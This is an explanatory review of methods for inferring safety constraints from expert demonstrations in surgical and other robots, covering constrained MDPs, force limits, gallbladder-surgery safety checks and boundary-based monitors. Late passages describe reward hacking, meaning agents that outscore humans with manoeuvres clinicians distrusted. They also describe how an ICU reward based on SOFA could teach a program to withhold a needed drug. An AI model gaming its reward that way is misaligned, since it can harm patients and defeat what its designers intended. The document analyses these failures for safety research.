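# Inferring safety constraints from demonstrations in robotics and surgery

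## What it means to infer a safety constraint from demonstrations

Constraint inference from demonstrations is a branch of robot learning that uses recordings of experts doing a task safely to recover the limits they kept to, such as limits on speed, distance to a pedestrian or force on an organ. Engineers use it when the experts have never written their rules down in a form that a machine can use. It grew out of the older problem of working out which objective a given controller optimises. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) traces that problem back to Rudolf Kalman in 1964.

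Suppose a robot has to hold back tissue so that a surgeon can see behind it, and a hospital has recordings of surgeons doing this task. In the recordings, no surgeon pulls with more than 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object. Each recording is a demonstration, which shows the situations an expert met and the actions they took during one run of the task. The problem is to infer from these demonstrations what limit, if any, the surgeons were obeying.

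At least three answers fit:

- The surgeons have a rule, spoken or not, that nobody pulls this tissue harder than 3 newtons, because it may tear.
- There is a limit, but it lies higher, say at 6 newtons, and nobody came near it.
- Three newtons was enough to open the view. Pulling harder would have gained nothing, so nobody did, and the recordings carry no information about where danger begins.

A robot built on the first answer stops at 3 newtons and may be useless on a patient whose tissue needs 4. A robot built on the second will pull at 5, which will injure someone if the first answer was correct.

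More recordings of the same kind do not help much, because safe demonstrations give only a lower bound on the force limit. If the surgeons always complied and their strongest recorded pull was 3 newtons, the limit is at least 3 newtons, but any higher limit would also fit the recordings. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, note more generally that it is unclear how to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits.

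In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) call a state guaranteed safe if every constraint consistent with the demonstrations allows it, and guaranteed unsafe if every such constraint forbids it. In the tissue case, if we assume nothing about why the surgeons pulled as they did, everything up to 3 newtons is guaranteed safe and nothing is guaranteed unsafe. The cautious response is to plan only within the guaranteed-safe region, but this is often impossible because the region may be tiny or disconnected. In their example of a robot arm in a cluttered home, nobody can guarantee that a new movement is safe unless the demonstrations came right up to each of the many obstacles.

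Force may also be the wrong quantity to limit. If the surgeons also never stretched the tissue by more than 2 centimetres, a limit on stretch would explain the recordings just as well as a limit on force. But stiffer tissue takes more force to stretch the same distance, so a robot could stay within the stretch limit while exceeding the force limit. Researchers call measured quantities like force and stretch "features", and many methods need someone to choose them in advance.

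A value might also never appear in the demonstrations because the equipment cannot produce it. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may stay below 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and below 4 m/s² because its engine can do no better. They reasonably count both as constraints, since both affect what the driver does, but only the speed limit would still apply if the car had a stronger engine.

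The third explanation led to errors in a small experiment. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) simulated two experts crossing a six-by-six grid. One preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. From ten runs by each expert, the paper's algorithm correctly marked the water cells as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless cells that neither expert had any reason to enter. This is the same mistake as inferring that more than 3 newtons is forbidden because 3 newtons was enough.

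A common convention instead prefers the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an expert who takes a detour around the middle of a grid. A forbidden middle row explains the detour. Forbidden rows at the top and bottom would be equally consistent with it but wouldn't help explain it, so the convention leaves them out. If pulling harder would have brought the surgeons no benefit, their recordings can be explained without a limit on force, so the convention infers no limit and gives no protection against pulling too hard.

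### The decision problem behind the recordings

To state exactly what is missing, one has to write down the problem that the expert was solving. It has these parts:

- A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.
- The dynamics are the way the situation changes when somebody acts, for instance how far the tissue moves when the arm does.
- The task objective is what the expert wants to achieve, here a clear view in little time. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by maximising a score, it goes by the name of reward.
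- A safety cost is a number for how unsafe a situation or action is.
- A budget is the limit that the total safety cost must not exceed.

The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, puts these together. In the notation of Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, the problem is to find the policy π that

maximises G(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

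subject to J_j(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c_j(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ ξ_j for every j = 1, …, n.

Reading from the inside out:

- s_t is the state (the situation) at time step t, and a_t is the action that the policy picks there.
- r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for that step.
- c_j(s_t, a_t) is the j-th safety cost for the same step. There can be several: one for force, another for closeness to a vessel.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, step 100 counts for about 37% of what step 0 does.
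- Σ_t adds up over all time steps, and E takes the average over everything that is random: the starting state, the dynamics and any randomness in the policy.
- G(π) is therefore the average total reward of the policy, J_j(π) its average total of safety cost j, and ξ_j the budget for that cost.

For the tissue, a simple choice is a single cost c that equals 1 at any step where the force exceeds 3 newtons and 0 otherwise. J(π) is then the average (discounted) number of steps above 3 newtons.

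Discounting is an awkward fit for safety because it gives later harm less weight. With γ = 0.99 and one step per second, a tear ten minutes into the operation would count about 0.25% as much as a tear at the start. One can set γ very close to 1, or sum over a fixed number of steps with no discount, as Kim and colleagues do.

Ordinarily, somebody supplies the rewards, costs and budgets, and a computer searches for the policy. Constraint inference starts instead from demonstrations of an expert's policy and infers the costs c_j and budgets ξ_j. When it uses tools from reinforcement learning, it is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). Most ICRL methods take the reward as known, and the tissue case shows why. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) notes that it is hard to tell whether a piece of behaviour obeys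 a constraint, maximises a reward or does both. If the reward is unknown, both it and the constraint have to be guessed from the same recordings. Somebody who knows what a harder pull would have been worth to the surgeons can at least test whether the reward explains why they did not pull harder.

Doubling both the cost and the budget leaves the constraint unchanged, so neither has meaning on its own. Gaurav and colleagues therefore fix the budget at a chosen value and learn only the cost, which makes the result harder to interpret. Beuret (2025), writing about surgical robots, notes that a budget "is just a number" when the cost has no units or interpretable meaning, and somebody still has to calibrate it against safe behaviour.

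### Hard and soft constraints

Gaurav and colleagues illustrate the difference between hard and soft constraints with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". A hard constraint applies this limit to every run, while a soft constraint applies it to the average across runs, so some runs may exceed it. Other soft constraints cap the probability of a violation instead of the average.

The CMDP inequality is soft in general because J_j is an average. It becomes hard when safety costs cannot be negative and the budget is zero, because an average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if practically all of them are. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write a hard constraint directly, requiring that c(x_t, u_t) ≤ 0 with probability 1 at every time step, where x_t is the state and u_t the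 action. In the tissue example, c would be the force minus 3 newtons.

Gaurav and colleagues argue for soft constraints because, in a world with any randomness, the probability of a violation can rarely be brought to zero, so a hard constraint is usually impossible to meet. Beuret worries that a limit on the average allows rare catastrophes. Suppose the hardest pull in each operation must average no more than 3 newtons. Ninety-nine operations at 2 newtons and one at 50 average 2.48, which is within the limit even though one patient is badly hurt. Beuret still considers the CMDP a good starting point, because it is tractable and makes the trade-off between safety and performance explicit, but wants stricter guarantees on top. That seems right for a limit that guards against tearing an organ.

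The recordings do not settle this question either, because both a hard rule and a soft one could produce a set with no pull above 3 newtons. If surgeons exceed that force in one operation out of a hundred, fifty independent recordings will contain no such pull about 60% of the time.

### A warning about the word "cost"

The word "cost" has two meanings in the original papers. In optimal control, the branch of engineering that computes the best way to steer a system, a "cost function" is the task objective, such as the time, energy or path length that the controller tries to keep low. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) use the term that way in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Their method takes the cost functions as given and looks for an unknown unsafe set. In the CMDP literature, a cost measures danger, and it is the cost that is unknown. The symbol c varies too. Chou, Berenson and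 Ozay use it for the task objective, while Lindner and colleagues use it for the safety cost. Zhang and colleagues use both meanings of "cost" on one page, where "cumulative cost" is the reward with its sign flipped and c is the safety constraint. Here, "safety cost" always means the unknown measure of danger, and "task objective" means what optimal control calls the cost function.

### Why not copy the expert, or learn a single reward?

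Imitation learning uses recordings of surgeons to train a robot to do what they did. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a program learns to predict the expert's action from the situation. A small error takes the robot into a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next error is likely to be larger. A more serious problem is that imitation learning produces one policy for one task. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that each new task needs new expert demonstrations, and that an imitator generally cannot outperform its expert. A robot that has copied surgeons holding tissue to the left has not learned to hold it to the right. The same force limit would apply to both tasks, but the policy does not contain it as a separate part that could be reused.

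Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would make the expert's behaviour the best choice. The answer is ambiguous because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so IRL methods need extra assumptions to exclude such rewards. An inferred reward can represent safety as a penalty on whatever the expert avoided, but a large enough gain will outweigh that penalty.

Liu and colleagues use a route-finding example to show how a constraint differs from a penalty. The shortest path earns 10 but passes through a certain state, while a detour that avoids the state earns 9. The expert always takes the detour. Either forbidding the state or attaching a penalty to it would explain this choice. A penalty of 1.5, for example, reduces the short path's reward to 8.5. But in a setting where the detour earns only 8, a robot that learned this penalty would take the short path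 through the state, while a robot that learned the constraint would still take the detour.

A penalty on pulling tissue with more than 3 newtons of force prevents such pulls only until a harder pull saves enough time to outweigh the penalty. Stronger results include a proof by Lindner and colleagues that in some constrained Markov decision processes, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could return also permits unsafe behaviour. However, Hugessen and colleagues find that plain IRL can match the more elaborate inverse constrained reinforcement learning methods on several benchmarks.

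The example does not prove that a constraint is always the more accurate description. If surgeons would pull at 4 newtons to reach a bleeding vessel, then they treat exceeding 3 newtons as a penalty to weigh against other goals, and a robot that treats 3 newtons as an absolute limit will hold back when it should not. The advantage of a constraint is that it lets people control safety directly. Beuret objects that mixing safety with task performance hides the trade-off between them, so nobody can see or adjust it.

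### What can break the tie

Since safe recordings alone fit too many limits, every method brings in something else.

- **Closeness to the data.** Lindner and colleagues admit only policies that amount, in the chosen features, to a blend of the demonstrated ones, and so avoid having to know where the true limit lies.
- **The expert's optimality.** If a 4-newton pull would have shortened the operation and skilled surgeons still never used it, that is evidence of a rule against it, and Chou, Berenson and Ozay generate such passed-over options by computer and treat them as unsafe examples.
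- **Variety of tasks.** Experts with different aims under the same rule cover more of what the rule allows, so Kim and colleagues pool several tasks, while Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, request new demonstrations between starting points and goals picked to be informative.
- **Comparisons made by experts.** A surgeon can look at two recordings and pick the safer one, which gives an order of risk but, as Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, caution, no reliable measure of how large the risk is.

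## Why a safety cost is hard to write down in surgery and medicine

Researchers infer safety costs from recordings because surgeons find them hard to write down. For a robot that holds back tissue, surgeons would need a formula that uses only quantities the robot can measure. Few projects produce one. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies and found explicit safety constraints, formal verification and evaluation aligned with regulation in fewer than 3% of the applied ones.

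### Force limits depend on the tissue and the task

Shahid and colleagues warn against treating force limits as universal, even though a force limit looks like the easiest safety cost to write, because force has a unit and sensors can measure it. They cite a robotic ultrasound study by Duan and colleagues, which used contact forces between 0.5 and 5 newtons and capped them at 10.

A force cap chosen for pressing an ultrasound probe against a patient can be wrong for other tasks. Souipas, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools*, cite forces of 14 to 23 newtons for grinding a pig's skull and 176 to 198 newtons for drilling the shaft of a human thigh bone. A robot with the ultrasound cap could do neither job. The cap also gives no basis for deciding how hard a robot may pull on a gallbladder.

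Even for a single tissue, a limit in newtons is incomplete. Three newtons spread over a square centimetre make a pressure of 30 kilopascals. The same 3 newtons on a square millimetre, under the tip of a narrow grasper, make 3 megapascals, a hundred times as much. Inflamed tissue tears more easily than healthy tissue, and a pull that does no harm for ten seconds may cut off the blood supply if it lasts twenty minutes. The limit in the tissue example is therefore really a function,

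force ≤ F_max(tissue, contact area, duration, patient),

and the 3 newtons in the recordings would be one value of it. Surgeons adjust for these things as they work, but that doesn't mean they could write the function down.

### What a camera does not show

A robot also cannot use a safety cost if it cannot measure the cost's inputs. Abdelaal, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, using a task much like the running example, in which a robot grasps a flap of tissue and lifts it to expose what is underneath. They made two silicone flaps that look the same but differ in stiffness. Doubling the softer flap's length takes a stress of 55 kilopascals, compared with 151 kilopascals for the stiffer one.

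A human expert, instructed to be as gentle as possible, steered a da Vinci research robot through 60 demonstrations on the softer flap. The team then trained two imitation policies. Both received the camera images and the robot's joint angles, and one also received force readings. In 50 attempts each on the softer flap, the policy with force readings succeeded 76% of the time and the policy without them 26%. The policy without force readings also pulled harder, averaging 0.47 newtons against 0.29. On the stiffer flap, which was not used in training, the policy with force readings succeeded 3.5 times as often as the other and used roughly a tenth of the force.

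Force sensing made the robot gentler on average, but its strongest pull on the softer flap was still 6.65 newtons, compared with 7.08 without force readings. The sensing did not give the robot a limit, and if the true limit had been 3 newtons, both policies would have exceeded it. The sensor also sat underneath the flap, where nobody could put one in a patient. Newer surgical robots such as the da Vinci 5 offer force feedback, but Shahid and colleagues find that most learned surgical policies still use vision alone.

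Cameras also miss whatever lies below the surface. In keyhole removal of the gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder. The common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut and must stay intact, runs close by, often under fat and inflamed tissue. Most bile duct injuries happen because the surgeon misidentifies the anatomy, and few come from a slip of the hand (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026, *When accuracy hides risk*).

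### Harm that comes late and seldom

A surgeon who cuts the wrong duct during gallbladder removal may not notice. The patient may go home and return days later with pain, fever or jaundice, because bile is leaking or cannot drain. On the video, the harmful step looks like any other clip and cut. A safety cost c(s_t, a_t) has to assign a high number to exactly that step, but the evidence appears after the recording has ended, and someone has to trace it back to the right moment. Xiang and colleagues report that no dataset built to judge the safety of this step records bile duct injuries, so these datasets cannot be used to trace an injury back to its cause.

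The injuries are also rare, occurring in roughly 0.3% to 1.5% of keyhole gallbladder removals. A prospective study at a single centre, *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety*, recorded none, which limited what it could establish about predicting them.

Selecting which operations to include makes the problem worse. For *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge*, Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,000 gallbladder videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries. They left out every operation in which the surgeon had changed strategy because conditions were unsafe, for instance by switching to open surgery. That was reasonable because they wanted to test software on the standard procedure, but anyone who tried to learn a safety cost from these videos would never see a surgeon decide that carrying on was too dangerous.

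### A rule in words: the critical view of safety

Since surgeons cannot wait for injuries to find out what was unsafe, they use a check that they can make before cutting. Steven Strasberg and colleagues introduced it in 1995 as the critical view of safety. Before clipping anything, the surgeon should have established three things:

- Fat and fibrous tissue no longer cover the hepatocystic triangle, the area between the gallbladder, the liver and the bile duct.
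- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver bed.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

This check is about as close to a written safety constraint as surgery gets. An engineer could set the safety cost to 1 whenever a robot clips before all three conditions are met and to 0 otherwise, with a budget of zero. Guidelines from several surgical societies recommend the check, and Alapatt and colleagues cite evidence that it prevents over 97% of major bile duct injuries when surgeons carry it out properly. They also cite studies in which surgeons could achieve the view in 90 to 95% of operations, though in ordinary practice they often achieve it in only 10 to 15%. They attribute the gap to overconfidence and to the subjectivity of the assessment, which requires someone to judge when the triangle has been cleared.

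The challenge that Alapatt and colleagues ran for SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons, shows how far trained experts agree on this. According to the society, each laboratory had previously used its own inconsistent "ground truth", often with few annotators or non-experts. The organisers therefore trained their raters and set an exam that required at least 75% agreement with expert ratings. Twenty-seven people passed and seven failed. Twenty of those who passed then rated the videos, with three raters per video.

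On the 700 videos meant for training software, Xiang and colleagues count the raters who judged all three conditions met:

| Raters who judged the view achieved | Videos |
|---|---|
| None | 360 |
| One of three | 146 |
| Two of three | 90 |
| All three | 104 |

The panel was unanimous on 464 videos (66%), most of which it failed. Of the 340 videos that at least one expert passed, all three passed only 104. Fleiss' kappa for these votes is about 0.47, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was therefore only moderate, even with a written rule, training and an exam.

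Software trained on these ratings has the same difficulty. The challenge scored programs by mean average precision, which measures how well a program ranks frames that meet a condition above frames that do not. A perfect score is 100. The best entry scored 69.09, compared with 59.05 for an existing method. It scored 85 on the cleared triangle but only 57 on "two and only two structures", the condition most directly related to cutting the wrong duct. Part of that gap arises because average precision tends to be lower for conditions that fewer frames meet.

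But a surgeon needs a decision, and a ranking of frames does not provide one. Xiang and colleagues built a check that analyzes the 90 seconds of video before the surgeon places the first clip, then either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to keep verifying. They first set its threshold in the standard way, to allow false confirmations in about 10% of the videos where the panel's majority found the view lacking. The 300 test videos included 238 of these, and the check wrongly confirmed 25, close to the target. The error rate was higher when the raters disagreed, at 21% (8 of 39) for videos that one of the three raters had passed and 9% (17 of 199) for those that no rater had passed. The 21% figure is rough because it rests on only 39 videos, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 37%.

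Xiang and colleagues argue that this pattern is built in. If π is the share of disputed videos among all the failures, then

overall error rate = π × (error rate on disputed videos) + (1 − π) × (error rate on clear failures).

In the training videos π was 0.27. Suppose the overall error rate stays at 10% and better software halves the error rate on clear failures from 6% to 3%. The error rate on disputed videos then rises from 21% to 29%, because the standard method loosens the threshold until the overall rate reaches 10%. The next videos to cross the threshold are the ones that look most like successes, which some experts would also have passed. A budget on the average safety cost has the same weakness, since the violations it allows can be concentrated in the cases that experts find hardest.

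A stricter threshold, which limits the error rate on disputed videos separately, reduced false confirmations among them to 2 of 39, but only 6 of the 62 videos with an adequate view were confirmed in time. Under either threshold, about half of all confirmations were wrong, partly because adequate views were uncommon in the test set. The software used here recognised the conditions less well than the best challenge entry, so better software might improve these results. As it stands, the check could remind a surgeon to look again, but a robot could not rely on it as a safety cost.

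Surgeons also judge safety by more than whether the critical view was achieved. In *A multi-national, video-based qualitative study to refine training guidelines*, Adrales, Ardito and colleagues asked 11 expert surgeons to rate six items in each of ten gallbladder operations as safe or unsafe. The surgeons gave 238 "unsafe" marks in 660 ratings, with wide variation between raters. Some marks meant that the operating surgeon had not achieved the critical view. Others were given to steps completed safely, either because the technique was poor or because the rater feared a later complication. The experts also noted that an operation can be safe without the view when unusual anatomy or severe disease makes it unattainable. A program trained on these marks would have to learn from a single label that mixes outcome, technique and predicted risk.

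### Rewards in intensive care

Intensive care poses a similar problem. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to hospital records to look for better doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The natural reward is survival, for example 1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and 0 if not. But if doctors revise the treatment every four hours for five days, they make 30 decisions and the program gets only one number at the end. The reward is 0 whether a patient dies after 29 good decisions and one bad one or after 30 bad ones. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing many patients, and sicker patients both get more treatment and die more often, which makes treatment look harmful. Shahid and colleagues describe the same sparse and delayed rewards in surgical tasks such as dissection.

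Designers can add an intermediate score to give the program earlier feedback. A common choice is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, which gives each of six organ systems between 0 and 4 points, so that 24 is the worst total. Suppose the program earns a reward whenever the score falls and pays a penalty whenever it rises. With S_t for the score at step t, the rewards over a stay of T steps add up to

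Σ_t (S_t − S_{t+1}) = S_0 − S_T,

because every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. No treatment can change S_0, the score on arrival. What the extra reward favours is a low final score, which is not the same as survival.

Suppose survival earns a reward of 10 and each point of the final score subtracts 1. Under treatment A, 90% of patients survive and the average final score is 6, so the average total is 9 − 6 = 3. Under treatment B, 85% survive and the average final score is 5, so the total is 8.5 − 5 = 3.5. The program would choose B, although more patients die. Raising the reward for survival to 100 makes A better, by 84 to 80, but then nearly all of the reward comes at the end again. If there is no discounting, a neater fix is to add the final score, S_T, back at the end of the stay. The extra rewards then total S_0 under every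 treatment, so they can speed up learning without changing which treatment is best.

The SOFA score, which rates organ failure, partly measures the treatment itself. On the original scale, a patient with low blood pressure who gets no drug for it scores 1 point for circulation. If a small dose of noradrenaline brings the pressure back to normal, the same patient scores 3. A program rewarded for lowering the score could therefore learn to withhold the drug. Problems like this are one reason to infer treatment limits from patient records instead.

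### Competing aims and distrusted manoeuvres

Most surgical tasks have several aims at once, and designers usually combine them in a weighted sum. Shahid and colleagues find that this frequently produces policies that sacrifice clinically relevant safety constraints for speed. Better weights do not always help. Take three made-up ways of holding back the tissue:

| Method | Time | Strongest pull |
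|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 20 minutes | 2 newtons |
| Middle | 16 minutes | 4.5 newtons |
| Fast | 10 minutes | 6 newtons |

If each newton counts as much as w minutes, the totals to minimise are 20 + 2w for the gentle method, 16 + 4.5w for the middle one and 10 + 6w for the fast one. The middle method beats the gentle one only if w is below 1.6, and it beats the fast one only if w is above 4, so no value of w makes it the best choice. But a surgeon who wants to finish as quickly as possible without pulling harder than 5 newtons would choose it. This is a good reason to state safety as a limit, though someone still has to decide what the limit should be.

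Asking surgeons which recording is safer may not settle the safety cost. Beuret warns that their answers may mix aims that sometimes conflict, such as low tissue stress and a short procedure. One surgeon may then favour the gentle method and another the fast one, and a safety cost fitted to both sets of answers may be inconsistent.

In December 2025 Beuret also described what an incomplete reward can lead to. On some tasks, Beuret's agents outscored humans on the stated reward by making effective but unintuitive manoeuvres that the clinicians did not trust. Shahid and colleagues call the general problem reward hacking, in which a program finds a shortcut that satisfies the formula but violates what clinicians intended.

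Beuret does not name the tasks or say whether any of the manoeuvres would have hurt a patient, so the account is evidence that clinicians distrusted the manoeuvres, but not that the manoeuvres were dangerous. The clinicians may have spotted a risk that was missing from the reward, or they may have distrusted a good technique because no human had tried it. Beuret proposes learning constraints from human demonstrations, in the hope that clinicians will trust an agent that stays within them. These constraints would exclude a dangerous shortcut, but they could also exclude a harmless improvement, since neither appears in the recordings.

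### The case for writing constraints by hand

These difficulties do not apply equally everywhere. In bone surgery, engineers write constraints by hand and commercial robots enforce them. The usual form is an active constraint, also known as a virtual fixture, which is a boundary in space that the robot helps the surgeon to respect. The safe set here is a set of tool positions. Souipas and colleagues divide the work into two steps:

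- **Definition.** The team fixes the shape of the boundary and anchors it to the patient. In image-based systems, they match landmarks on the exposed bone to a CT or MRI scan taken beforehand, a process known as registration. Other systems build a model from landmarks that the surgeon touches during the operation.
- **Enforcement.** The robot tracks its tool and reacts at the boundary. MAKO, a robot arm for knee and hip replacement, pushes back against the surgeon's hand. NAVIO, a handheld tool for knee replacement, slows or stops its cutting burr.

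The boundary can enclose a safe region that the tool should not leave or a forbidden region that it should not enter. It does not have to be inferred from demonstrations, and a surgeon can inspect it before the first cut. It also works well. In a cadaver study that Souipas and colleagues cite, the front cut on the thigh bone was off by 0.4 degrees with MAKO and 4.7 degrees by hand, and the back cut was off by 0.5 degrees with MAKO and 2.3 degrees by hand.

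Bone suits this approach because it is rigid. Three numbers for position and three for rotation locate every point of the bone in the robot's coordinates, and a tracker on the bone can update all six if the leg moves. The task is also geometric, since the surgeon has to remove a planned volume of bone to fit an implant and leave the rest intact.

When a robot lifts a flap of soft tissue, each point of the flap moves by a different amount, so a scan from before the operation no longer shows where a vessel lies. Souipas and colleagues distinguish static constraints, which stay fixed as the tissue deforms, from dynamic constraints, which change with it. A dynamic constraint needs a reliable estimate of the tissue's shape at every moment, even when blood, smoke or instruments block the view.

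Their experiment shows that defining a boundary can be harder than enforcing it. An operator traced the boundary with a scalpel during the procedure, and software tracked the scalpel using a single ordinary camera, with no scan or optical tracker. The software located objects correctly only 54.7% of the time. Once a boundary existed, their small robot kept the operator out of a forbidden region in every attempt. When the operator pushed outwards from a safe region, the tool strayed past the boundary by 2.7 millimetres on average, for about three quarters of a second. An error of that size may be tolerable in some bone work, but a normal common bile duct is only about 6 millimetres wide. The boundary was also static, so it would not have followed moving tissue.

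Even a perfectly tracked boundary would only partly solve the tissue example, because it limits where the tool may go but not how hard it may pull on tissue it has to touch. A hospital could still write some of the constraints by hand, such as a forbidden zone around any vessel it can locate and a force cap that no surgeon would ever want to exceed. The demonstrations would then be needed only to infer the stricter force limit below that cap, which changes with the tissue and the patient.

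## Building a safe region from demonstrations alone

The simplest way to infer a constraint from safe recordings is to draw a boundary around the states that the experts visited and treat everything outside it as suspect. Statisticians call this support estimation. The support of a distribution is the set of values it can produce, which here means the states that the experts have some chance of visiting. If the experts never do anything unsafe, every state in the support is safe. This method does not require knowing what the experts were trying to achieve or having recordings of accidents.

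In the tissue example, the upper boundary is 3 newtons, regardless of why the surgeons did not pull harder. Support estimation also sets a lower boundary. If every surgeon kept at least half a newton on the tissue, a robot that respects that boundary is not allowed to let go.

For a single quantity like force, the boundaries are the lowest and highest recorded values. For many quantities at once, engineers use one-class classification, in which a program learns to recognise a category from examples of that category alone.

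### A boundary and a way back from it

Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2018) developed an early version for robots in *Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations*. One of their motivating examples was a surgical robot that must not put too much tension on tissue. They used a one-class support vector machine, which computes a score g(x) for each state x. The score is roughly a weighted count of the recorded states close to x, minus a threshold, so it is positive inside the boundary and negative outside. Engineers choose what share of the data to leave out as outliers. If they choose 5%, the limit in the tissue example could end up slightly below 3 newtons.

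Leaving out rare states is a problem when a state is rare only because it occurs once per run. In a run of 1,000 steps, the starting position makes up 0.1% of the data, so a boundary that drops the rarest 5% may exclude it. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest a separate boundary for each time step. This works well if the demonstrations keep the same pace, but it can require many more demonstrations if they don't.

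The robot normally follows a policy that it learned by imitation. Before each step, it compares its score with the size of its next command. If a command that large could take it over the boundary, it switches to a recovery procedure:

- It makes a tiny random movement and checks whether the score rises or falls.
- If the score falls, it reverses the direction.
- It takes a small step in the better direction, then checks again whether the imitation policy's next command is acceptable.

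The procedure needs no model of how movements change the scene. The permitted movements shrink towards zero near the boundary, so a robot that cannot find a way back stops. Stopping is a better fallback for an arm above a table than for one holding a patient's tissue under tension.

Lee and colleagues prove that the robot stays inside the boundary if a command of size ‖u‖ changes the state by at most K‖u‖ and the score changes by at most L per unit of change in the state. A command can then lower the score by at most LK‖u‖, and the robot can proceed whenever its score is higher than that. But staying inside the boundary prevents harm only if no unsafe state lies inside it, which safe recordings cannot confirm. The proof also assumes that the boundary stays the same from one step to the next. If each time step has its own boundary, a robot that stands still can end up outside the next one.

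In a simulated test, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a goal without touching two forbidden regions that had not been specified to it. The recovery procedure reduced collisions by 83% compared with imitation alone, but the robot completed only 65% as many runs.

The other test used a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to follow a red line on a piece of gauze that a platform was shaking. The demonstrations contained no shaking. A run counted as a collision if the tool strayed more than 4 millimetres from the line. With the recovery procedure, collisions fell from 76% of runs to 12%, and completed runs rose from 24% to 52%. In the remaining 36% the robot neither collided nor finished. The guarantee did not cover this test, because the platform changed the state even when the robot did nothing.

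The gauze test favoured support estimation. Every demonstration followed the line exactly, and "unsafe" meant straying from the line, so staying close to the data was almost the same as staying safe. The two differ when a safe action is missing from the recordings, as a 4-newton pull might be.

### Different limits for different steps

The same movement can be right at one moment of an operation and wrong at another. When a surgeon removes dead tissue, the grasper must stay closed on the way to the tray and open once it is there. Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019), in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, therefore learned separate limits for each subtask.

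The researchers began with JIGSAWS, a public collection of recordings in which eight surgeons practise suturing, knot tying and needle passing on bench models with a da Vinci robot. They concluded from these recordings that the critical quantity depends on the task. The orientation of the needle driver matters for inserting a needle, and force matters for tightening a knot. They learned the limits from a different set of recordings, in which five people who had never used a surgical console moved blocks with a Raven II research robot to simulate removing dead tissue. For each of six subtasks, they set the limits at the lowest and highest tool position and grasper angle recorded in ten fault-free runs.

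To test these limits, they added faults to the robot's commands and used video to check whether each fault led to a failure. They tried the limits as recorded and also with a margin of one standard deviation:

| Simulated fault | Margin | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump (20 trials) | None | 10 | 0 | 7 | 1.7 seconds |
| Sudden jump (20 trials) | One standard deviation | 0 | 10 | 0 | – |
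| Dropped block (16 trials) | None | 6 | 0 | 2 | 14.4 seconds |
| Dropped block (16 trials) | One standard deviation | 6 | 0 | 1 | 11.4 seconds |

The monitor detected dropped blocks well with either the recorded limits or the small margin. For jumps, it caught every failure with the recorded limits but raised seven false alarms, and with the small margin it missed every failure. The recorded limits also differed from the point at which harm began. Opening the grasper slightly beyond its limit did not drop the block, which fell only at angles above about 0.8 radians.

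Ten runs are too few to reliably find the highest and lowest values that safe runs can reach. If eleven runs are interchangeable, the eleventh has a 1 in 11 chance of setting a new maximum for any given quantity. The monitor has 48 limits, an upper and a lower one for each of three coordinates and a grasper angle in each of six subtasks. If these were independent, about 99% of new safe runs would break at least one. They are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the experiment does not measure it because every trial in the table included an injected fault. The monitor must also identify the current subtask to apply the right limits, and its division of the block task overlapped with the correct one by only 75%.

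A year later, part of the same team stopped relying on safe data alone. In *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020) trained a separate classifier for each surgical gesture on examples that people had labelled as correct or erroneous.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) returns to using only successful runs and sets the margin in a more principled way. Its best score comes from a network trained to turn ordinary observations into random noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. Unusual observations land far from the centre of the bell, and the score is the squared distance from that centre. The method then uses more successful runs to set a threshold for each moment of the task, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs will set off an alarm. On several manipulation tasks,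 in simulation and on real robots, this caught failures faster and more accurately than earlier detectors.

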